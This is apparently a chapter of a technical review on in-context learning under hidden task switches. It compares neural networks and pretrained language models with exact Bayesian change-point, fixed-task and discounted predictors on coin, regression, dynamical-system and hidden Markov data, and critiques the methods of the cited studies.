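Genewein and colleagues give the general argument. Each training step draws a task $\tau$ from a distribution $\psi$, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss. A task here is a whole set of change points, with a symbol probability for each segment. Since the network never sees $\tau$, its training sequences follow the mixture

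$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x_{1:n})$$

For any predictor $\rho$, the expected extra log loss compared with $\xi$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a sum over all sequences $x$ of length $n$:

$$\sum_{x} \xi(x)\,\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if $\rho$ gives every sequence the same probability as $\xi$. A network's probability for a sequence is the product of its step-by-step predictions, so these must also match the mixture's predictions. The mixture's prediction for the next symbol, $\xi(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n-1})$, is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For switching sequences, the average is over all segmentations, and the run-length recursion computes it explicitly.

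A network reaches this optimum if and only if some setting of its weights reproduces the mixture's predictions and training finds that setting. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory can't, in general, reproduce those predictions. They extend the argument to predictors that see only the last $k$ symbols, for any fixed $k$. With tasks A and B and a hazard rate of 0.01, however, a window of a few dozen symbols would lose very little, because the switching filter settles after about eight 1s.

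The argument also assumes an unlimited supply of sequences. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that the loss on a finite training set is lowest when the network reproduces the distribution of that set, so a large enough network could memorize the set. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by drawing new sequences throughout training.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a network trained this way as nearly indistinguishable from an explicit Bayesian predictor. This holds only for contexts that are reasonably common in training, because the expected loss weights each context by its probability. Suppose the training sequences come from task A or task B and never switch. Thirty 1s followed by thirty 0s then have a probability of about $10^{-24}$. An exact Bayesian prediction exists for this context, but the context will never appear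 in training, and a wrong prediction there adds practically nothing to the expected loss.

### Coin flips with hidden change points

In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained small recurrent networks to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. These networks read one symbol at a time and carry their memory forward in the activity of their units. At each step of the training sequences, the probability of a 1 had a fixed chance of jumping to a new value between 0 and 1. Networks with only 11 gated units achieved 99% of the possible improvement over chance, averaged over 20 training runs. A "leaky" predictor, which forgets at a constant rate, was about five times as far from the optimum.

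The networks also changed their predictions more just after a change point, at the same moments as the exact predictor and by almost the same amount. Foucault and Meyniel could estimate the networks' uncertainty from the activity of their units. A linear function of this activity correlated at 0.82 with the precision of the exact Bayesian estimate, although training had rewarded only accurate predictions.

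Genewein and colleagues broadened this comparison to include transformers and several rules for where the changes fall. Their sequences had 256 binary symbols, and each segment's probability of a 1 came from the prior behind the KT estimator. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added stack memory, and 16-layer transformers, each from 10 random initializations, and measured cumulative regret on 10,000 test sequences. One reference was an oracle that is given the change points but has to estimate the probability in each segment. The next table gives the results for networks tested on the same kind of data they were trained on.

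| Segment lengths | Reference predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Oracle | All architectures learned the change points and reached the oracle's level quite reliably |
| Repeated halving (the PTW prior) | PTW | The best run of each architecture was near the optimum, the plain recurrent network slightly worse; typical runs varied |
| Switches less likely the longer a segment lasts (the LIN prior) | LIN | All runs of all architectures matched almost exactly |
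| Any length from 1 to 256, equally likely | No exact reference used | The networks had lower regret than LIN |

These matches are strong evidence because PTW and LIN are exact for data from their own priors. On such data, the average gap in total log loss equals the divergence between the network and the exact predictor, by the formula above. If a network's total log loss over 256 predictions averages half a bit more than PTW's, the average divergence is about 0.002 bits per prediction, which corresponds to a difference of less than 0.03 in probability for predictions near one half.

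The best runs on the PTW data show that suitable weights exist, but the spread between runs shows that training doesn't always find them. The transformers' results, however, varied little between initializations in a preliminary sweep on PTW data. Larger networks of every type generally did better in that sweep.

For the last row of the table, Genewein and colleagues say that no exact Bayesian predictor is known. But the recursion of Adams and MacKay covers this case. If a segment is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 256, the hazard rate at run length $r$ is

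$$H(r) = \frac{1}{257-r}$$

Combining this with the KT estimator gives the exact prediction, and the computation is small for 256 symbols. The networks did better than LIN, which shows that they learned something about these segment lengths that LIN's prior lacks. Their distance from the optimum has not yet been measured.

### Other switching rules and longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues also tested networks on switching rules they had not been trained on. When segment lengths were uniformly distributed, networks trained on LIN data performed almost exactly like LIN. Networks trained on PTW data did slightly better than PTW itself, but this advantage seemed to be smaller for networks that had matched PTW more closely on the original data. The advantage therefore probably came from learning the training prior imperfectly.

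In the length test, networks trained on 256-symbol sequences from the PTW prior had to predict sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. All architectures fell further behind PTW as the sequences got longer. LSTMs, with or without a stack, degraded least. In a 512-symbol example, the transformer's predictions got worse from around symbol 256, the length of its training sequences.

Some of this decline comes from the test, because the PTW prior depends on the total length. A change after symbol 128 has a probability of 1/2 in a sequence of 256 symbols, 1/4 in one of 512 and 1/32 in one of 4,096. A network that had learned its training prior perfectly would assign this change far too high a probability in the longest sequences. The LSTM showed signs of this on a 512-symbol sequence without any change, where its losses were largest around symbols 128 and 384.

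Results from networks trained on 32 symbols support the same conclusion. These networks did worse than networks trained on the tested length, on both longer and shorter sequences. A shorter sequence can't overload a network's memory, so the mismatch in the prior must cause the extra error on shorter sequences. Repeating the length test with LIN data would help test this explanation, since LIN's hazard rate depends only on the run length and stays the same in longer sequences.

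### Linear examples followed by quadratic ones

What does a network do with a switch if its training data contained none? Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on regression with two inputs. Each training sequence came from a single function, either linear or quadratic:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = \frac{w_1x_1^2 + w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt3}$$

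Each sequence had new weights, and the labels had no noise. Of the three training curricula, the sequential one used linear functions for the first half of training and quadratic functions for the second. The mixed one also started with linear functions but then used both types. The random one used both throughout.

Rød and colleagues gave the network up to 20 examples from one function, followed by up to 20 from a function of the other type, and then tested its prediction of a new value of the second function. They averaged the squared error over 1,000 batches for each combination.

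More linear examples before the switch raised the error on quadratic queries. More quadratic examples after it lowered the error, but each additional one helped less. With no linear examples, the error was almost always near zero once there were more than two quadratic ones. The sequentially trained network recovered fastest. The randomly trained one recovered least, and after many linear examples, further quadratic examples hardly helped it.

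The same patterns appeared when quadratic examples came first, but the sequentially trained network did much worse in this direction. Rød and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an ability when training moves on to something else. The other two networks did about equally well in both directions.

### Is the persistence an error?

Rød and colleagues call the lasting influence of the first task "interference" and leave a comparison with closed-form predictors to future work. They deliberately excluded switches from training to see how the learned procedure generalizes. The hazard rate of the training data was therefore zero, and a Bayesian predictor with that prior would also adapt slowly.

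Strictly speaking, the training data don't determine a right answer for these prompts. Without noise, a context of three or more examples that contains both types almost never fits a single linear or quadratic function, so its probability is zero under both hypotheses and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Assuming a tiny amount of noise makes the answer definite. The predictor then fits a linear and a quadratic function to all the examples by least squares and predicts with the one that leaves the smaller error.

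For long contexts, the average error of this predictor on a quadratic query depends only on the ratio of quadratic to linear examples. The table gives this error for a predictor whose prior assigns equal probability to both types and for one whose prior includes only quadratic functions. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 2.

| Quadratic examples per linear example | Error if both types are possible | Error if only quadratic functions are possible |
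|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A predictor that allowed for switches would need only three quadratic examples, however many linear ones came before. The first is inconsistent with the old function, the first two are enough to determine the new weights, and the third confirms the function type.

Both fixed-task predictors reproduce the main pattern that Rød and colleagues found, including the diminishing returns. They also suggest why the sequential curriculum looked so robust. A network that has forgotten linear functions has no linear fit to abandon when the task switches. It treats the linear examples as noise around zero, which shrinks its estimate of the quadratic weights but never leads it to the wrong function type. Its fast recovery may simply be a result of its forgetting, in which case the sequential curriculum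 is not a way to train networks to handle switches.

The mixed and random curricula ended with the same mixture of functions, so that mixture can't explain the difference between them. The difference could come from the order of training or from chance. The error bars cover variation between test prompts, so they don't show how much networks trained with the same curriculum would differ.

When the context held very few quadratic examples, adding a few linear ones sometimes lowered the sequentially trained network's error on quadratic queries. Rød and colleagues suspect that the linear examples pull the network towards smaller quadratic coefficients. The linear function is independent of the quadratic one, so its examples can't improve an optimal prediction. If the effect is real, the network was not predicting optimally from the quadratic examples alone, even though short contexts without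 a switch are the easy case.

One could test how much of the persistence follows from the training data by comparing contexts with the same ratio of old-task to new-task examples, such as 5 + 5 and 20 + 20. A fixed-task predictor has roughly the same error in both, while a network that favors recent examples should do clearly better with 20 + 20.

### An exact comparison for networks trained without switches

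In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sources that never change, then tested them on sequences whose source changed partway through without any signal. They compared the results with the exact Bayesian predictor for the training data, which assumes that the source never changes.

One experiment uses coins. In its first training condition, as in the running example, the probability of a 1 is either 0.2 or 0.8 for the whole sequence. In the second condition, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. In the tests, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. The table shows the regret of the next prediction after 256 symbols.

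| Probabilities in training | Change after | Exact fixed-task predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 64 symbols | below 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 128 symbols | 0.57 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 64 symbols | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 128 symbols | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the first row, the 192 new symbols have long outweighed the 64 old ones. In the second, both stretches have 128 symbols, so 1s and 0s balance on average. A small chance surplus of either symbol then determines which task the predictor favors. It stays on the old task in nearly half of the sequences, which adds 1.2 bits of loss in each. The transformer had the same problem and took longer to recover after a longer first segment, as expected from its training data.

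The match was less exact during the recovery. When the change came after 128 symbols, the transformer trained on two probabilities had up to 0.17 bits less regret than the exact predictor, with the largest difference 100 symbols after the change. For the transformer trained on all probabilities, the difference never reached 0.01 bits. This is probably because only the second transformer was trained on contexts with even splits. An even split of 256 symbols has a probability of about $10^{-26}$ if the source is fixed at 0.2 or 0.8, but 1 in 257 if all probabilities are equally likely.

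Feder and Urbanke found the same slow adaptation with a more complex source. Each of the 64 possible tokens stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. After 256 tokens, they replaced the transition probabilities of one or both chains. The next table gives the regret after 1,024 tokens for one setting of the source.

| Change after 256 tokens | Exact fixed-task predictor | Transformer |
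|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 bits | 0.066 bits |
| One chain | 0.236 bits | 0.239 bits |
| Both chains | 0.417 bits | 0.416 bits |

Even 768 tokens after the change, the old evidence still accounted for most of the regret. Changing both chains added about twice as much regret as changing one. The exact predictor must show this doubling on average because it treats the chains separately. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not prove that the network computes a posterior. But it does help answer the question raised by *When Context Sticks*, because it shows that a transformer can adapt slowly while making predictions close to the best possible for its training data.

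They also predict that language models will adapt to a shift as slowly as a predictor that assumes a fixed source. This would follow if every training document kept a single topic and purpose throughout, but many don't. The hazard rate of ordinary text is therefore probably above zero, which makes the prediction more doubtful for ordinary text than for their synthetic sources.

### Checking the learned hazard rate

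A network trained on hidden task switches learns the hazard rate of its training data. Foucault and Meyniel found direct evidence for this in networks trained on sequences that changed more often, which made larger updates during testing, as the exact predictor does. For a network to follow switches, its training sequences therefore have to contain them, at about the frequency and spacing expected in use.

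The bound from Koolen and de Rooij implies that the loss changes little if a network underestimates a low switch rate, so the network may need a lot of training data to learn that rate. For the same reason, a low average loss is weak evidence that the network has learned the right rate.

A better check is to keep the weights fixed and vary the length of the first segment at test time. Suppose three networks have learned to predict symbols from tasks A and B. The first was trained without switches, the second with a constant hazard rate of 1/15, and the third with segment lengths drawn uniformly from 10 to 20 symbols. The average segment length is 15 symbols for both the second and third networks. The test sequence is a run of 1s followed by 0s. The table shows how many 0s the exact predictor for each training set needs before it gives another 0 a probability of at least one half.

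| 1s before the switch | No switches in training | Constant rate of 1/15 | Segments of 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 2 | 0 |

The predictor for segments of 10 to 20 symbols rules out a switch after only five 1s, so it needs as many 0s as a fixed-task predictor before it starts to predict 0. After fifteen 1s, a switch is quite likely anyway, and a single 0 is enough. After twenty-five, it gives a 0 a probability of about 0.8 before the first 0 appears, since no segment in training lasted that long. Testing at a single length could easily miss the difference between two of these networks. For example, a switch after five 1s can't distinguish the first from the third. Dudley and colleagues trained on the same range but tested only a switch after 12 symbols.

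Position in the sequence can distort this check. If every training sequence starts with a new segment and switches once, run length equals position until the switch, and a network could learn to expect a change at a certain position. The PTW-trained LSTM whose loss was highest around symbols 128 and 384 had evidently learned something similar. Sequences with two or more switches help distinguish run length from position, because the same run length then occurs at different positions.

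It also helps to test networks trained at different hazard rates on the same sequences and to repeat each training run several times. Otherwise, a difference in recovery time could come from the test data or from one unlucky initialization. Results on segments well outside the training range deserve less weight, since training hardly constrains what a network does there. The new segment should use a task that has not yet appeared in the context, because a network that can recall an earlier task may recover faster at the same hazard rate.

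## When an earlier task returns

When a task returns after an interruption, a predictor can learn it again from scratch or use what it learned the first time. Change-point models with independent segments always learn it from scratch. A hidden Markov model over tasks can reuse the earlier evidence, because both occurrences of the task correspond to the same hidden state.

The difference matters only for tasks the predictor has to learn from the context. The switching filter is given tasks A and B in advance, so it takes three observations to adjust to the return to A, just as it did for the first switch to B.

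### Ten 1s, ten 0s, ten 1s

Suppose each task is a coin that lands on 1 with an unknown probability, drawn separately for each task and uniformly between 0 and 1. Task A produces ten 1s, task B produces ten 0s, and then A returns and produces ten more 1s. The context marks both change points but doesn't identify the tasks.

At the start of the third segment, a predictor that resets gives a 1 a probability of 0.5. A predictor whose model includes only two tasks reuses the counts from the first segment and gives 11/12, or 0.92. A predictor that assigns equal probability to a return to A and to a new coin gives 0.71, which rises to 0.83 after a single 1. The table gives each predictor's total log loss over the third segment, in bits, both when the segment returns to A and when it comes from a new coin.

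| Predictor | A returns: ten 1s | New coin: five 1s and five 0s |
|---|---|---|
| Always resets | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Always returns to A | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Allows for either | 1.7 | 12.3 |

Allowing for both possibilities takes at most 1 bit more than the better of the other two approaches. Picking out the right earlier task takes more bits as the number of earlier tasks grows. With twenty equally likely tasks, it can take up to 4.3 bits, while recalling a coin saves only 2.5. Recall is therefore most useful when tasks are hard to learn or a label identifies them.

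The run-length recursion can't reuse the evidence from task A when A returns, even if it detects both change points. At the start of the third segment, no run length covers A alone. Run length 10 covers only B's observations, and run length 20 mixes A's and B's, which puts the prediction at 0.5. A predictor that reuses tasks has to keep separate evidence for each one, and if switches are unmarked, it must also infer which observations come from the same task.

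### Interleaved systems with labels

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks much harder to learn than a coin. Each task is a linear dynamical system with a state of five numbers. Multiplying a state by an unknown 5 × 5 orthogonal matrix gives the next state, with no noise. The matrix rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. The average squared length of a state is 1, so always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1.

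Each training context has 251 positions and interleaves segments of random length from up to 25 systems. An opening and a closing label mark each segment. The pairing of labels with systems changes between contexts, so the network has to learn it from each context. A returning system continues from the state where it stopped, so full recall requires both the system's matrix and its last state.

The next table shows the expected squared error of three ideal predictors when one of five earlier systems returns. The earlier segments were long enough to determine every matrix.

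| Step after the opening label | Learns the system again | Recognizes the system from its states | Uses the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the label, the best guess at the first step is the average of the five possible next states. Only one system could have produced the first state, so that state identifies which system has returned. The label therefore matters only at the first step, but relearning the system produces a total error of 4.

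### The order in which the abilities appear

Daniels and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.42 million parameters and tested it throughout training. Each test context contained ten states from each of 1 to 19 systems, followed by the opening label of one of those systems and that system's next ten states. In the main tests, the system that returned was the first one.

During training, the network gradually got better at learning the first system in a context. It took longer to learn to restart for a new system. At first, earlier segments interfered with later ones, and errors were much higher in the third segment than in the first. This changed after about 2 million training contexts, and by 4 million the network restarted well.

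Daniels and colleagues found a larger gap between the first step after a return and the steps that follow. Predictions from the second step onward improved early in training, while the first-step error stayed high and then fell abruptly. The fall began after about 15 million training contexts when the test contained one earlier system, and after about 25 million when it contained five.

The delay may arise because first steps after a return are rare in the training data and require an extra lookup. In contexts with one to five systems, they make up only about 1 to 3% of predictions, so they contribute little to the average loss. Second steps are just as rare, but there, as at most other positions, the network applies a matrix inferred from the context to the state just observed. At the first step, the latest token is a label, so the network has to look up the last state before it can apply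 the matrix. Daniels and colleagues make the related argument that an approximate mechanism that works at most positions reduces the pressure to learn a better one.

By 62.5 million contexts, the first-step error was about 0.015 regardless of how many systems came before. Errors at later steps still grew with the number of systems, even though the label identified the right one. These errors should also have stayed level if the network had fully used the label at those steps.

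### What misleading labels do

Daniels and colleagues then changed the final label, or the states after it, in ways that never occur in training.

| Final label | States that follow | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of another earlier system | The first system continues | Error rises sharply late in training | Almost unaffected |
| One not yet used in the context | The first system continues | Error near 1, as for a new system | Accurate until about 30 million contexts, then much worse |
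| That of the first system | A new system starts | Prediction follows the label | As good as with a correct label |

The network thus relied on the label at the first step and mostly on the states afterwards. The label still had some effect at later steps, since a previously unused label eventually made the network treat a familiar system as new.

None of these responses is strictly an error. Like the contexts that mixed linear and quadratic examples, these contexts have zero probability in training, so the training data don't determine whether the network should rely on the label or the states. The tests show which evidence the network uses, but not how well it weighs that evidence.

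A more informative test of accuracy used correct labels. Daniels and colleagues arranged the earlier segments so that every system would reach the same next state. Because that state could not show which system had returned, the network needed the label to predict the second step. With two systems, its second-step error was near 1, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary tests. Ignoring the label and averaging the two candidates would have given an expected error of 0.5. Errors also stayed high at the third step, even though the system could by then be identified from the states. The later-step mechanism is therefore not exactly Bayesian, although these unusual histories may also have disrupted the network's predictions.

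In this test, the first-step error still fell late in training. Daniels and colleagues take this as support for label-based recall, but the support is weak because all the candidate systems predict the same state and no label is needed to choose between them.

### Separate circuits for starting and continuing

To look for separate mechanisms inside the network, Daniels and colleagues removed as many connections between its components as they could while keeping the error low at one chosen step. The full network had 32,936 connections. A circuit of 200 connections had an error of 0.01 at the first step and 0.64 at the second. Another, of 40 connections, had an error of 0.32 at the first step and 0.02 at the second. The two circuits shared no connections.

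This fits the behavioural evidence well, but the pruning experiment was small. It used a single arrangement of five systems and a network from an earlier training run, in which the matrices came from a different distribution. The circuits may depend partly on those five systems.

Daniels and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The prompts contained two Spanish sentences with English translations and a third Spanish sentence to translate. When the labels were "X:" and "Y:", accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. With "Spanish:" and "English:" as labels, the gap disappeared, so the model could already start a translation. These results support a difference between starting and continuing an answer,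 but they don't test recall after an interruption, because the task never changes within a prompt.

### Hidden Markov sequences in pretrained models

In those experiments, labels mark every return. A stream of symbols from a hidden Markov model has no such labels, so a predictor has to infer from the symbols how each hidden state behaves and which one is active. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave such streams to Qwen and Llama models without training them further. They used 234 settings, with 2 to 64 hidden states or symbols and contexts of up to 2,048 symbols.

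In many settings, the models' accuracy approached that of the Viterbi algorithm given the true probabilities, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden states and predicts from the last one. Using only that sequence discards uncertainty that the exact filter keeps, although Dai and colleagues call the algorithm's accuracy the theoretical optimum. In the running example with tasks A and B, after a long run of 1s and then three 0s, the Viterbi sequence still ends in A and gives another 0 a probability of 0.21, while the switching filter gives it 0.51.

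Model size made little difference, except that the smallest models did somewhat worse. The models outperformed predictors based on the last few symbols, small networks trained on the sequence itself, and Baum–Welch, the standard method for fitting a hidden Markov model to data. But in a later study, the same group tuned its baselines extensively, giving Baum–Welch ten random restarts, and found it accurate even in very short contexts, where language models were not.

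The language models did worst when transitions or symbols were close to random, and when the hidden state changed slowly. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, since the Viterbi algorithm also had low accuracy on nearly random sequences. In one setting with eight states that changed slowly, the Viterbi algorithm needed 512 symbols to reach its best accuracy, even though it was given the true probabilities.

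### An algorithm that uses recent symbols

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, examined how the models make these predictions. They tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models, mostly with four hidden states, and used the exact filter as the reference. No baseline matched the language models in every setting. The closest were spectral methods, which work from the frequencies of short symbol sequences, and n-gram predictors, which learn from the context how the last $n$ symbols relate to the next.

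They then examined Qwen3-1.7B's activations. They used a probe to test whether a linear formula could recover an algorithm's intermediate result from them. To test whether the model used that result, they patched the activations to match another sequence and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly.

The two tests often gave different results. When states changed slowly and symbols were noisy, probes could recover the exact filter's beliefs from the first few layers, but patching redirected the prediction only when applied to later layers. Probes easily recovered the predictions of a bigram model, which uses only the latest symbol, in both of the settings examined most closely. Patching those predictions had almost no effect in the slow, noisy setting but a strong effect when states changed quickly and symbols were clear.

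An n-gram predictor with a window of four symbols had the strongest effect across both settings. The 2026 study concludes that language models use finite-window approximations instead of optimal inference, even where a longer memory would improve predictions.

Such a predictor reuses what it learned in earlier states without storing each state separately. It learns its weights from the whole context and never resets them, while a window of the last few symbols indicates the current state. When a state returns, the weights learned on earlier visits apply as soon as its symbols fill the window.

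A short window may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the running example with a hazard rate of 0.01, after a long run of 1s and a single 0, the best predictor limited to the last four symbols gives another 0 a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.24 for the full filter. After three 0s, the probabilities are 0.76 and 0.51. The shorter memory makes the predictor respond faster to real switches but also to false ones.

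The patching results don't rule out a longer memory, because patching the exact filter's beliefs also redirected predictions in both settings. An activation can also summarize text from well before the window. Changing only the older symbols would test this more directly. For example, when the last four symbols are 1, 0, 0, 0, the full filter gives another 0 a probability of 0.51 if they follow a long run of 1s, but 0.79 if they follow a long run of 0s. A four-symbol window with fixed weights gives 0.76 in both cases.

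Some failures had little to do with the difficulty of the sequence. Most of the models failed to continue a string of one repeated letter, probably because of how their pretraining handled repetition. The OLMo models got worse in contexts of 1,024 symbols or more, and Llama 3.1 8B's performance dropped sharply at 4,096. For Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues found no clear relation between entropy and the remaining gap to the exact filter. This differs from the 2025 results, but the new tests did not include the slowest-changing states from that study.

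### Hidden states and tasks

A recurring hidden state and a recurring task can have the same mathematical description, but they usually last for very different lengths of time. Both studies measure the speed of change by $\lambda_2$, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. It is close to 1 when states change slowly. For four states with the simple transition rule described earlier, in which all switches are equally likely,

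$$\lambda_2 = 1 - \tfrac{4}{3}h$$

where $h$ is the hazard rate.

| $\lambda_2$ | Hazard rate | Average duration in symbols ($1/h$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.038 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.0075 | 133 |

The models came closest to the optimum at the top of this table, where a state lasts for only a few symbols. A task in a conversation or an agent's log is more like the states in the bottom row, where Dai and colleagues often found slow convergence or a lasting gap from the optimum.

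A task can also take far more information to describe than a hidden state. With four symbols, three probabilities describe a state's emissions, and a model can learn them by counting. Describing one of Daniels and colleagues' systems takes a whole matrix, and tasks in ordinary text can link long inputs to long outputs. A window of four tokens would rarely be enough to recognize such a task.

The symbol-stream experiments also averaged accuracy over many sequences at fixed context lengths. They did not measure reuse directly by comparing the first visit to a state with later visits. If a model reuses what it learned, it should recover faster on the second visit than on the first, even when the first segment was long enough to learn the state.

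Data from mice come somewhat closer to recurring tasks. In an experiment by the International Brain Laboratory, mice saw a stimulus on the left or right and turned a wheel to choose a side. Neuroscientists had fitted the choices with a hidden Markov model, in which each state is a strategy linking the stimulus to the choice, and it predicted 82.2% of choices correctly. With more than 1,000 trials in context, a language model averaged 86.2% over seven mice. Since most trials fall within a period of one strategy, this average is weak evidence of how the language model handled a return to an earlier strategy. In a second experiment, rats had to follow reward probabilities that drifted at random. Extra context hardly helped the language model on this task, and it remained well behind a specialized model.

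## Testing whether a pretrained language model forgets or detects a change

The hazard rate of a pretrained language model's training text is unknown, so the best available test is to prompt the model with data from a source with known statistics, change those statistics partway through, and see which reference predictor comes closest to the model's output. Two studies from 2025 did this with coins, dice and numerical readings, and both concluded that language models discount old evidence at a constant rate. Their data show that recent observations affect predictions more than older ones, but not that the discount rate is constant, because neither study fitted a predictor that detects changes.

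### From the prompt to a comparison

The source has to be simple enough that the exact posterior can be computed, as it can for a coin. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) used prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails, then on" and recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, whose probabilities then have to be multiplied.

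These probabilities don't add up to 1, because the model also assigns probability to other words. If "heads" gets 0.06 and "tails" 0.02, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Gupta and colleagues warn against applying a softmax to the probabilities instead, as earlier work had done. Here that would give 0.51 and 0.49, hiding nearly all of the model's preference. (A softmax over the two logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, gives the same result as the division.) If the outcomes' combined probability is very low, the result means little. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, interpret an answer only if the admissible outcomes have a combined probability of at least 0.3.

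Wording and labels also affect the results. Gupta and colleagues averaged over 50 phrasings and found that every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. In their experiment, the coin switches from mostly heads to mostly tails, so a lasting preference for heads would delay recovery. The same preference would speed up recovery if the coin switched from tails to heads, so a test should run both directions.

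After inserting the switch and recording the language model's prediction at every step, the experimenter fits fixed-task, discounted and change-point predictors to those predictions. All three should include the same adjustment for language models that over- or underreact to evidence in general. Otherwise a predictor might fit worse because of the size of its reactions rather than its memory. Another predictor worth including for coin flips is the "window average" used by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts that the next flip will correct an imbalance among the last few, as in the gambler's fallacy.

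The comparison then uses sequences left out of the fitting. It scores each reference by how closely it matches the model's predictions, not the coin's true bias. Suppose the coin now has a 0.25 chance of heads and the model gives heads 0.40. A reference that gives 0.42 describes the model better than one that gives 0.26, even though 0.26 is a better forecast of the coin.

### Fifty flips at 0.75, then fifty at 0.25

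Gupta and colleagues drew 50 flips from a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, then 50 from a coin with a 0.25 chance. The exact posterior for a fixed task had roughly the right shape but adapted too slowly to match the models. They then discounted the counts of earlier flips by a factor γ, which they fitted to each model.

| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory in flips | Weight of the latest flip |
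|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 69% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 9% |

In half of these models, the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones together, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. At γ = 0.31, the fitted predictor gives heads a probability of at least 0.69 after any head and at most 0.31 after any tail. These predictions are hardly estimates of a coin's bias, and a model that tends to repeat the last outcome would produce much the same numbers.

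They also report that instruction tuning generally lowers γ. Of the three pairs in the table that allow this comparison, γ falls for Gemma and Llama but rises for Mistral, whose effective memory grows from 3 flips to 11. With only three pairs and no error bars on γ, the evidence for this pattern is weak.

A run with 200 flips converged in a similar way, according to the appendix. This run could have helped distinguish constant forgetting from a fixed-task predictor. With constant forgetting, recovery would take the same number of flips as before, while a fixed-task predictor would need more flips, in proportion to the length of the sequence. However, the paper gives neither a recovery time nor a fitted γ for that run.

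### Dice and numerical readings

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the test to a die whose most frequent face changes and to readings whose mean drops from 2 to −2, with a standard deviation of 1. Both changes come at step 51 of 100. Their discounting tempers the whole posterior instead of multiplying counts, so their values of γ aren't strictly comparable with the ones above. They chose γ to minimize the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the filter's.

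Every fitted γ was below 1. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with and without instruction tuning, and describe a lower γ after tuning as a consistent pattern. This contradicts the coin study's result for Mistral. A language model has no finite list of possible next readings for the numerical task, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they made one.

The main argument for the discounted filter rests on splitting the error into the divergence of the model's prediction from the best-fitting filter and the divergence of that filter from the true distribution. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the models are proficient discounted updaters.

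The 13% is weaker evidence of a close match than it looks, because Kullback–Leibler divergences don't add up in this way and the "total" isn't the model's actual error. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.75, the filter gives 0.5 and the model gives 0.6. The model's divergence from the filter is 0.03 bits and the filter's divergence from the truth is 0.21 bits, so the first part is 12% of the sum. But the model's divergence from the truth is only 0.08 bits, a third of the supposed total, and its prediction differs considerably from the filter's. A poor filter makes the second part large, which makes the model look like a close match to the filter. The argument also needs the model's divergence from a change-point predictor, so that readers can see whether that predictor or the filter fits the model better.

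Zhang and colleagues also clustered one model's final-layer activations from all 100 steps into two groups. The split fell almost exactly at the switch. But the switch was in the middle of the sequence, and activations that merely drifted with position would also split there. A discounted estimate would produce a similar split, since it is close to the old value before the switch and close to the new one soon after. Moving the switch to step 30 and adding a control sequence without a switch would at least show whether position alone explains the result.

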